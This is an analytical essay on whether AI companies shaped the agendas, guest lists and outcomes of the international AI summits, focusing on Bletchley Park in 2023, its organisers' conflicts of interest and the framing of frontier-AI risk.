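# Industry influence on the international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

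## How the summits are organised and what influence would mean

At the international AI summits, governments discuss artificial intelligence with researchers, the companies that build it, and civil society organisations such as trade unions, rights groups and charities. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each held one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. Heads of state and the chief executives of large AI developers attend. Governments have issued declarations and companies have made promises, none of them legally binding.

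Critics with different outlooks have accused the AI industry of shaping what governments discussed at the summits. "Industry" here means companies that build or sell AI, their investors and their trade bodies. It excludes philanthropies and advocacy groups, although they also try to influence AI policy.

| Place | Date | Official name | Approximate attendance | Main text agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
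| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 150 | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | No official headcount; 20 governments listed | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Seoul Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (58 signatories on the day) |
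| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 600,000 recorded | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (88 countries and organisations at adoption, later 91) |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | – | – |

The attendance figures count different things. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set a limit of around 100 participants for Bletchley, and its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put the eventual number at about 150. The official list for Seoul, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names governments and organisations, not people. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi, but the New Delhi total includes members of the public at a huge conference and exhibition. We can therefore infer little from the increase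 from 150 to 600,000 about how many people had a say in the text.

Support for the texts has varied too. At Seoul, the leaders' declaration drew far fewer signatures than the ministers' statement (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsements according to the state broadcaster (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) and 91 in a later count (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

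### The host decides

Most big summit series, such as the annual UN climate conferences, grow out of an institution. States negotiate a treaty that sets up an organisation with a permanent office (a secretariat), which convenes the meetings. The AI summits have no treaty, no permanent secretariat and no membership rules. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the series as improvised, with each host choosing the guests and setting the agenda. The memo comes from people sympathetic to the series. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind it, and two of its 30 authors work at Google DeepMind.

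For Bletchley, the British government invited 27 other countries and the EU to the ministers' day, and a smaller group of them to a leaders' session the next day. The Seoul summit, which Britain co-organised, kept the same list. Hosts can also limit a guest to certain sessions. In Seoul, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. France involved a much wider group, with India as co-chair and a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. India then dropped the invitation-only rule and let the public in.

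Even the choice of host is informal. In January 2026, Switzerland announced that it was willing to host the 2027 summit, with funding already secured and the final decision left to the Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). About three weeks later, the Swiss president said in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

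Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The official names roughly reflect the changes in focus, from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India. In a 2026 follow-up with the same main title, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat.

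This arrangement makes influence easy. A company that wants a subject added to the programme or kept off it has to persuade only one government, and within that government a small team. Before Bletchley, two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened the talks with other countries and with leading AI developers. No membership rule requires a host to balance its guest list. Hosts also have their own reasons to listen to companies. Velasco and colleagues count it as an advantage of the flexible format that a host can fit the event to its "national interests, industry needs, and political priorities". The series also moves to a new country each time, which suits organisations with permanent policy staff better than charities that have to raise money for travel. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), who advocate a larger role for civil society, complain in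 *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that without a multi-year agenda, civil society groups keep reacting late.

The same looseness makes influence hard to trace. No central office keeps the papers from one summit to the next or checks who kept their promises. A topic that never reached the draft programme may leave no record. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, points out that most information about industry influence is not public. The study therefore relied on interviews with experts.

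### Capture and agenda-setting

Critics usually allege "regulatory capture", a term people use loosely. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that results from industry influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism. This excludes bad policies that industry did not influence, as well as successful lobbying for policies that benefit the public. On this account, some industry participation is inevitable and even desirable, since officials need industry's technical knowledge.

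The definition is broader than the classic one. In the model that goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count lobbying to weaken or prevent rules. People arguing about the summits cite both motives, sometimes together, so it helps to ask which one a critic has in mind.

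A summit does not regulate anything, so applying the test to one means treating something softer as the "outcome": a declaration that leaves something out, a voluntary promise where a law was possible, or a year of ministers' attention spent on one problem and not another. These outcomes can still affect later policy. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. But anyone who alleges capture has to trace the summit's effect on later policy and say what the public interest was. Wei and colleagues decline to settle which outcomes count as capture of AI policy, because people dispute the goals of regulation and the goals sometimes conflict.

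Agenda-setting is deciding which questions people will discuss before they take any decision. The summit host formally holds this power because it writes the programme. Wei and colleagues treat agenda-setting as something companies do as well, by shaping the information that officials rely on. A company can run a workshop for policymakers that presents certain harms as the important ones, or publish its own safety policy early so that regulators start from that text. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful. A government can therefore have full formal control of its agenda when somebody else has supplied most of the ideas in it, so evidence that the host approved the programme does not establish who shaped it.

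### Subjects, people and remedies

The claim that industry "narrowed" the summits can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Influence can affect which subjects a summit discusses. The UK government focused the Bletchley summit on two dangers of frontier AI, its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments.

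Industry influence can affect who is admitted. When attendance is capped at around 100, organisers have to choose whom to exclude. A larger summit does not guarantee access either. Hickok and colleagues report that in New Delhi, where anyone could attend, the organisers kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

Influence can also concern the remedies considered, especially whether companies' duties should be voluntary or binding. Several participants at Bletchley suggested that the existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, according to the UK government's summary of the meeting. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the New Delhi text, more than two years later, as still containing only voluntary principles.

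A summit's agenda, attendance and outcomes need not change together. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the range of subjects widened and attendance grew enormously, but the declarations stayed voluntary. These changes may look like progress to someone who cares mainly about who gets in, but not to someone who wants enforceable rules.

### Two criticisms that pull apart

Some critics say the summits focused on the wrong dangers. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", partly because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already happening. This complaint is about priorities, and it becomes a claim about industry influence only when critics add that companies steered the discussion towards future risks. They reason that talk of catastrophe from future models keeps scrutiny off today's products and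 may make those products seem more impressive. If such talk does lead to rules, only the largest firms may be able to afford to follow them.

Critics also make a nearly opposite complaint, that commercial interests pushed safety off the agenda. According to the consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official Paris programme at the last minute. They also moved a panel on the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, to a side event. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi continuing the shift away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions, which are home-grown companies promoted by their government. They also report accusations of "corporate capture". On this view, companies and investors gain when governments use a summit to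 announce deals, while safety requirements would only add expense and delay.

So one set of critics sees a session on loss of control as a symptom of industry influence, and the other sees its cancellation as one. They could both be right if the companies' interests changed between 2023 and 2025, if different companies wanted different things, or if the aim all along was to avoid binding rules, which either agenda could serve. But each of these explanations needs its own evidence. If any agenda would have confirmed the suspicion of influence, that suspicion can't explain why the summits had the agendas they did.

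### Two rival explanations

Defenders of the companies' presence say there was no alternative, because developers hold the models and know most about them. Velasco and colleagues call their inclusion "crucial" and argue that leaving them out would strengthen the role of states but reduce the summits' technical depth and practical effect. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and attended all four summits, says in Singh and Cuéllar's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026) that many decisions about a technology run through private firms and that governments can take years to catch up. This seems right, and it justifies having the companies attend, but having them help write the programme would need a separate argument.

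Another explanation is that the host governments shaped the summits and companies attended as guests. On this view, Britain wanted a summit about frontier safety, France one about investment and India one about development, and each got what it wanted. Cuéllar recalls that in Paris the French were keen to present Europe as closer to the frontier, after years in which it had been seen mainly as a regulator. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the Delhi event as a display of India's own AI ambitions, meant to attract business and show off Indian models.

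Influence is hard to identify because host governments and companies often want the same thing. A government that hopes to attract data centres may choose investment as a summit theme without being lobbied.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Dates would help establish whether companies influenced a summit's theme. If a host fixed the theme before it consulted the companies, they can hardly have dictated it in those talks, though they may have influenced ministers earlier. But the dates can be too close together to show which came first. The British government published its five objectives for Bletchley on 4 September 2023, and its representatives began formal discussions with developers in early September as well.

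Documents would help more. Comparing successive drafts of a programme or declaration with letters and meeting notes could show that a passage disappeared after a company objected to it, or that the company asked and the host refused. The outcome shows who prevailed only where the host and industry wanted different things, so those cases are the most informative.

Another way to assess influence is to compare the summits with one another. If the subjects changed with each host while the leading companies' wishes stayed much the same, that favours the view that governments set the course. A feature that survived under every host, such as the reliance on voluntary promises, needs another explanation. Possible explanations include industry pressure and governments' own reluctance to accept binding international rules. To distinguish between these, it would help to know whether any government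 proposed binding language and who opposed it.

One can test the claim that the companies had to be there by looking at what they supplied, such as access to models before release or test results that governments could not have obtained otherwise, and at whether they kept their promises. Another consideration is whether a law could have compelled them to provide the same information.

None of this settles whether the public lost anything, which is the other half of the capture test. That depends on what happened to the subjects the summits left out. Britain defended the omissions in 2023 by saying that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and the Council of Europe was indeed negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy at the time. Leaving these subjects out at Bletchley did little harm if that work produced results, but a good deal more if the summits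 drew ministers and money away from it.

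## Bletchley Park, 2023: how frontier AI became the subject

In March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley summit, British AI policy was mainly about economic growth. The UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency. Ministers did not plan to legislate at first because they thought new legal duties might hold back innovation, and they noted that industry had praised their approach. The white paper mentioned existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, in a box about risk assessment. A proposed central team would monitor AI risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can).

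Even this brief mention pleased some academics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response in which a researcher called it encouraging and looked forward to advising the government. So by March the idea was in ministers' plans, at the bottom of the list, and people outside the companies wanted it to have higher priority.

### Downing Street and the extinction statement

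On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). In a joint statement afterwards, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the executives said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary steps the companies were considering and ways for countries to cooperate on safety and regulation. The executives also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team with £100 million in initial funding.

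The meeting shows that the companies had access to the prime minister early on, but we can't tell from a joint statement who raised existential threats. Two details also count against the idea that the executives talked Sunak into the Bletchley agenda that afternoon. The risks they discussed included disinformation, which the summit later left out, and the government had already decided to fund the taskforce.

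Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging regulators to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a threat similar to a pandemic or nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed it, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had just left Google. Policymakers were then in "a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

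Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited both the experts' warning and the Downing Street meeting. The only people it quoted besides Sunak were five company executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI firm that OpenAI had just appointed as its technical integration partner. Palantir announced the same day that Britain would be its European headquarters for AI development.

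The government had many reasons of its own to hold a summit. It boasted in the same release that Britain ranked third in the world for AI, that leaving the EU let it act faster, and that the sector employed 50,000 people. The prime minister wanted to lead on a new technology and attract American firms, so he did not need much lobbying. The theme was still fairly open in June, when officials promised a meeting on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems".

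### How the subject narrowed over the summer

By September frontier AI had become the summit's subject. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had taken over the taskforce in mid-June, and it later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Matt Clifford, another investor, started work as one of Sunak's two summit representatives on 1 August. On 24 August the UK government named Bletchley Park as the venue (*UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November*, 2023). Three of the five objectives it published in early September referred to frontier AI by name.

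Formal talks with developers were only just starting, but the UK government wrote that the objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering", so it had already consulted somebody. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, is known to have met a cross-section of civil society groups the week before the objectives came out, which left little time to change anything. Four official events followed in October, one with techUK, the industry's trade body, and the others with the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute. The organisers promised to feed the results into the planning, but they had already fixed the scope.

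Clifford explained the choice to MPs on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its best model, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of $60 million, and that models due in 2024 would have had 10 to 100 times that investment. More investment generally meant more capable systems, but neither the government nor the developers could predict what the new models would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use them. Sunak therefore wanted governments to meet before the models arrived.

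An organiser gave this account after the event, but it is specific and makes sense. It also relies on a forecast of what a few companies would spend and build, which the government could hardly have made without information from those companies.

Sunak also pushed the theme himself. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that he was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". This suggests that he did more than accept his guests' agenda.

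### A word shared with the companies

In May the government named its taskforce after "foundation models", an academic term from Stanford for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In late July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. By September the government preferred the term "frontier AI". Its definition is very close to the Forum's but also includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

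The UK government acknowledged in its introduction to the summit that it had built on definitions of frontier AI used by "various civil society and corporate actors". Officials were already writing about "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, about seven weeks before the Frontier Model Forum existed, so the word "frontier" did not come from the Forum.

Focusing on "frontier" AI, the most capable models, made the few companies that build them the obvious experts. It also drew attention away from older and simpler systems, however much damage they do. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made this point in London on the first day of the summit, with an example that need not involve a frontier model. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, she asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan.

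### Why bias, misinformation and automation were left out

The government gave its reasons in its introduction to the summit, published in September and last updated on 31 October. It defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones. It then argued that a small set of harms was most likely to arise from frontier AI or a few specialised systems, and singled out misuse and loss of control. It considered these risks new and urgent, and said countries needed to discuss them together.

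Misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation could arise from AI at the frontier or away from it. The government said it did not want to minimise these risks, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway", together with each country's domestic work. It said work on other AI risks was going on in the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. At home, it pointed to the March white paper and wider work across government. The summit should therefore complement rather than duplicate these efforts.

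The official argument was therefore about the division of labour. It assumed that other bodies were neglecting frontier AI but dealing properly with other AI issues. It did not require bias to be less serious than a biological attack, so critics who answered only that bias was serious missed the argument.

Donelan defended the focus on frontier AI by saying that no in-depth work had been devoted solely to it. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, disagreed in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, writing that plenty of well-resourced organisations, often with links to technology companies, were working on catastrophic risks. Both could be right, because Donelan was talking about discussions between governments, where the gap was real, and Marsh about research groups and public attention. Marsh's better point is that governments can counter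 interests that are already well funded, and that Britain chose to support those interests instead.

The other half of the argument was weaker. CSIS defended the summit partly by pointing out that nine of the countries present, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. That was a good reason to invite them, but it also meant that Britain was leaving bias and misinformation to bodies in which they had no seat. The domestic process did not have much force either. In the white paper, ministers had put off even requiring regulators to take account of the five principles until parliamentary time allowed.

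Clifford defined the summit's scope less strictly than the introduction had. He told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk and rejected the split between long-term and short-term dangers. The summit also held a session on risks from AI's integration into society. The organisers seem to have loosened the scope in practice, though the emphasis did not change.

### The organisers and their connections

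Before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens published an investigation into the people behind the British effort, in which it blamed the agenda on "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many give high priority to preventing human extinction. The table combines the group's claims with interests that the government later disclosed.

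| Person | Part in the British effort | Connection | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce | Held shares in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty | His own investments |
| Matt Clifford | Summit representative; vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board | DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First | Investments by the co-founders |
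| Paul Christiano | Taskforce researcher | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which effective altruist funders support | Former salary; philanthropy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Taskforce adviser; later chair of the scientific report | Google gave his institute, Mila, $10 million from 2016 to 2022 | Company donations |
| David Krueger | Taskforce researcher | About $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism | Philanthropy |

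The facts are useful, but The Citizens put much of its case as questions, such as what role Clifford's connections had played in his selection. It gave no example of a decision that any of the five had changed to suit a company. Some of its wording also overstated the facts. The group described Clifford as "deep in Google money" because DeepMind's founders had invested in Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups. That investment gave him a relationship with Hassabis worth declaring, but not a stake in DeepMind.

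It may matter more that the two most prominent organisers were both technology investors who moved in the same business circles. Both held shares in Faculty at some point, and Clifford's declared holdings also include Phasecraft, a company that Hogarth chairs. People with this background knew the developers and could reach them easily, which is presumably part of why Sunak wanted them. They were also likely to see AI policy mainly as a matter for people who build and fund AI, an outlook that declaring interests cannot correct.

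### How the government handled the conflicts

Hogarth's case was the most direct, since the taskforce would test models from companies he partly owned. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords committee on communications, asked about it in September 2023. Munby (2023), the senior civil servant at the technology department, replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had gone through his holdings in detail and signed an agreement, which she declined to publish because it was commercially sensitive. Less than two weeks before the summit, they were still putting measures in place for individual holdings.

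The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has published the terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty, although the department did not consider Faculty within the taskforce's remit. The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he gained nothing from a later rise in Anthropic's value. He also arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, and agreed to keep out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest.

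This was a fairly strict arrangement, and the pricing rule addressed the worry that he might talk up catastrophic risk to raise the value of his shares. But the register has no dates for the sales, and the public had to take the terms on trust during preparations for the summit.

There is less on record about Clifford. The restrictions in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) apply to his later job as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. They include a promise to sell his shares in Faculty, and he has since sold them. His listed direct investments do not include any of the three companies from the Downing Street meeting.

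That list was incomplete. Democracy for Sale obtained a fuller one through a freedom of information request, and *Revealed* reports that it included stakes in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them through Entrepreneur First. The department had earlier refused to publish it. The department told Democracy for Sale, in *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, that Clifford had declared all relevant interests to it in full. If so, the fault was in the department's disclosure, not Clifford's. Even then, outsiders could not check whether the summit affected his investments.

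The question of industry influence came up again when two of the summit's main figures went to work for Anthropic. Sunak became a paid adviser in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, called him "the driving force" behind the summit in its *Business appointment application* (2025). It found that he had met Anthropic only in a group, at the May 2023 meeting and perhaps at large events, and that the government knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, but barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic for two years after he left office.

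Clifford announced in September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The science minister, McDonald (2026), said officials had agreed safeguards in August. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that the chair of the Commons science committee nevertheless called holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had alleged any impropriety.

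A job taken nearly three years after a summit is poor evidence of what someone was doing at the time, but it is better evidence about incentives. While still in government, officials and advisers who work on frontier AI can expect the frontier companies to be among their most attractive future employers.

### Company money and philanthropic money

The Citizens treated company money and effective altruist money as one influence, but the two have different implications. Krueger's grants came from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other funders with ties to effective altruism. If those funders helped put extinction risk on the agenda, that is donor influence on public policy. One can object to it, but it differs from industry influence, where companies get what is good for their business.

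Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. A small social circle therefore connected the charity, the company and eventually the British taskforce, which would help to explain how ideas spread among them. This does not show that the company was using the charity, and the movement's worries about AI might equally have shaped the company.

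Bengio's case is different because the money did come from Google. But it went to a large academic institute, and by 2023 he was publicly warning about the technology Google was trying to sell. It would be odd for a company to donate money in return for such warnings, so critics need to prove that Google wanted them.

### What scientists and rival companies thought

Many scientists with no company to promote shared the concern. The Cambridge researchers had welcomed the white paper's mention of existential risk two months before Sunak met the executives, and hundreds of people signed the statement in May. This suggests that companies did not invent the danger, but they may still have amplified it, since the government could have listened to other scientists who wanted different priorities.

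Neil Lawrence, who holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, was one of them. He told the Lords in September 2023 that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), he argued that the big companies wanted to keep their systems closed because they were dominant and did not want to be disrupted. He accepted that worries about bad actors were also serious. His testimony suggests that we should be careful about inferring people's opinions from their funding.

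At the same hearing, Hogarth said AI was underhyped, pointing out that the computing power available to a single model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company in which Hogarth held shares when he was appointed, objected that the focus on ever larger models overlooked other important trends.

The companies were divided over whether to release models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. Meta did this with Llama 2, and Stability AI favoured openness too. A developer can't take back an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous. Clifford told MPs that open release was among the hardest subjects at the summit. Supporters said it stopped a few American companies from controlling the technology, while opponents called it irreversible proliferation. CSIS found that the scepticism at Bletchley about open models seemed "almost entirely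 aimed at Meta's Llama 2".

A summit on misuse of the most capable models was therefore awkward for Meta and more comfortable for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which kept their best models closed. Those were the three companies in Downing Street in May. There is fairly good evidence that the framing suited the closed developers, but the claim that "industry" set the agenda is too broad. That doesn't mean the closed developers sought this advantage, since someone who sincerely feared that terrorists would misuse AI would also worry about open release.

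### Was catastrophic risk a distraction?

The Citizens accused the big technology companies of using talk of catastrophe to distract from their "present transgressions and failings", and of "pulling up the drawbridge" on competitors. Marsh also mentioned hype, but suggested, more kindly, that well-meaning technologists simply find the newest systems more interesting than duller harms.

To show an imbalance of power, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds spent on civil society work on AI. The comparison is loose, because the larger figure covers the whole industry's lobbying on every subject, while the smaller one covers a single fund. Neither figure measures spending in London on promoting catastrophic risk as a subject.

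The distraction argument also depends on what ministers would have done otherwise. They had ruled out early legislation in March, before the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement. The companies would have gained a lot if talk of extinction had drawn ministers away from a law on biased algorithms, but no such law was imminent. After the King's Speech in November contained no AI bill, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee not to expect one that session. The summit did not change British law on this point. Efforts to address present harms may have lost money and ministers' time, and perhaps a chance to get commitments from other countries.

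The stress on catastrophe did bring the companies a limited form of official oversight. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and nine developers agreed to let governments test new models, though the arrangement was voluntary and nobody could enforce it. Clifford called the testing "quite intrusive" and pointed out that each month of it kept a product from customers.

The AI companies' closeness to government did not depend on the subject either. Anthropic had taken part in discussions when ministers were worried about extinction, and it was still working with the government after their focus moved to productivity. In February 2025 a new British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, as Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) reported.

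Anthropic now calls for AI safety legislation. Its head for Britain and Ireland told MPs in a letter on 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that Amodei had just proposed principles for such laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In the same letter, she refused to give the MPs an unredacted copy of an outside evaluator's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

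The call for legislation is evidence against the theory that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to keep governments from acting. It is weaker evidence against the drawbridge theory, because a leading company might benefit from a limit that also holds back its rivals. Checking whether Anthropic supports rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors would help separate that motive from real concern.

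## Bletchley Park, 2023: who was invited and what was discussed

Matt Clifford planned for about 100 people at Bletchley, split roughly equally between cabinet ministers, chief executives of top AI companies, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, he said he limited numbers because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he said he would admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that the aim was to shut others out, and said he wanted to make sure that firms with potentially dangerous systems faced proper scrutiny.

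The UK government's list of confirmed attendees names 120 organisations, not counting the British government itself.

| Category | Organisations | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
| Governments | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

These figures count organisations, not people, but only about 150 representatives came, so most organisations probably sent one person. Industry had a third of the places, compared with the quarter implied by Clifford's plan, while academia and civil society together had 38% instead of half. Companies were still a minority, so if they dominated the summit, it was not because they outnumbered the other participants.

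UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* also counted 40 industry and related organisations, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. It classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, of which 18 were large established firms and 16 were start-ups and scale-ups that tended to be older and larger. The other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

Clifford's rule about the most powerful models did not last. The guest list included the German defence start-up Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, Salesforce and Sony. A meeting to scrutinise the builders of dangerous models did not obviously need all of them. The government was trying to attract technology firms to Britain at the time, which may have made it reluctant to turn them away.

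The academia and civil society category is also mixed, and includes universities, national academies, a British public research funder, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. Far fewer than 46 organisations were there to represent people affected by AI systems.

### Which critics got in

The organisers invited some of the industry's sharpest critics, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies; the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems; and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society. The Mozilla Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology were also invited. The organisers invited about as many groups that work mainly on catastrophic risks, such as the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement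 in May.

No trade union was on the list, and neither were Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International or Access Now. The critics who attended came mostly from research institutes rather than organisations with large memberships. This fits the criterion the UK government gave in its introduction to the summit, where it promised to bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, which a union representing workers dismissed by software has probably not thought about, even though it has thought about AI.

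Some attendees complained as well. Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, who lives in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society delegates were American or British if this was a global conversation. TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) also quoted her as saying that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". About three-quarters of the organisations listed under academia and civil society were American or British, which supports her first point.

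Twelve attending organisations and researchers issued a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then pass new ones, with independent testing, legal liability and penalties. They also wanted research that informs policy to be independent of industry. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a think tank that works on extreme risks, but it also joined the call for binding rules on present harms.

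### Two days with different guests

The first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables of ministers, companies, academics and civil society. Four dealt with the risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

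Officials discussed the main points of the sessions with the chairs and published them that evening in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Four of the eight chairs were ministers or officials from Canada, Singapore and Britain, and the others came from universities, research bodies and non-profits. None worked for an AI company, although Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the session on national policy, runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded.

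The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, but some participants talked to reporters afterwards. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly that the companies' presentations of their safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She left convinced that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could, and she wanted trade unions and ordinary people at future summits. Her account supports Clifford's statement that participants asked the companies tough questions.

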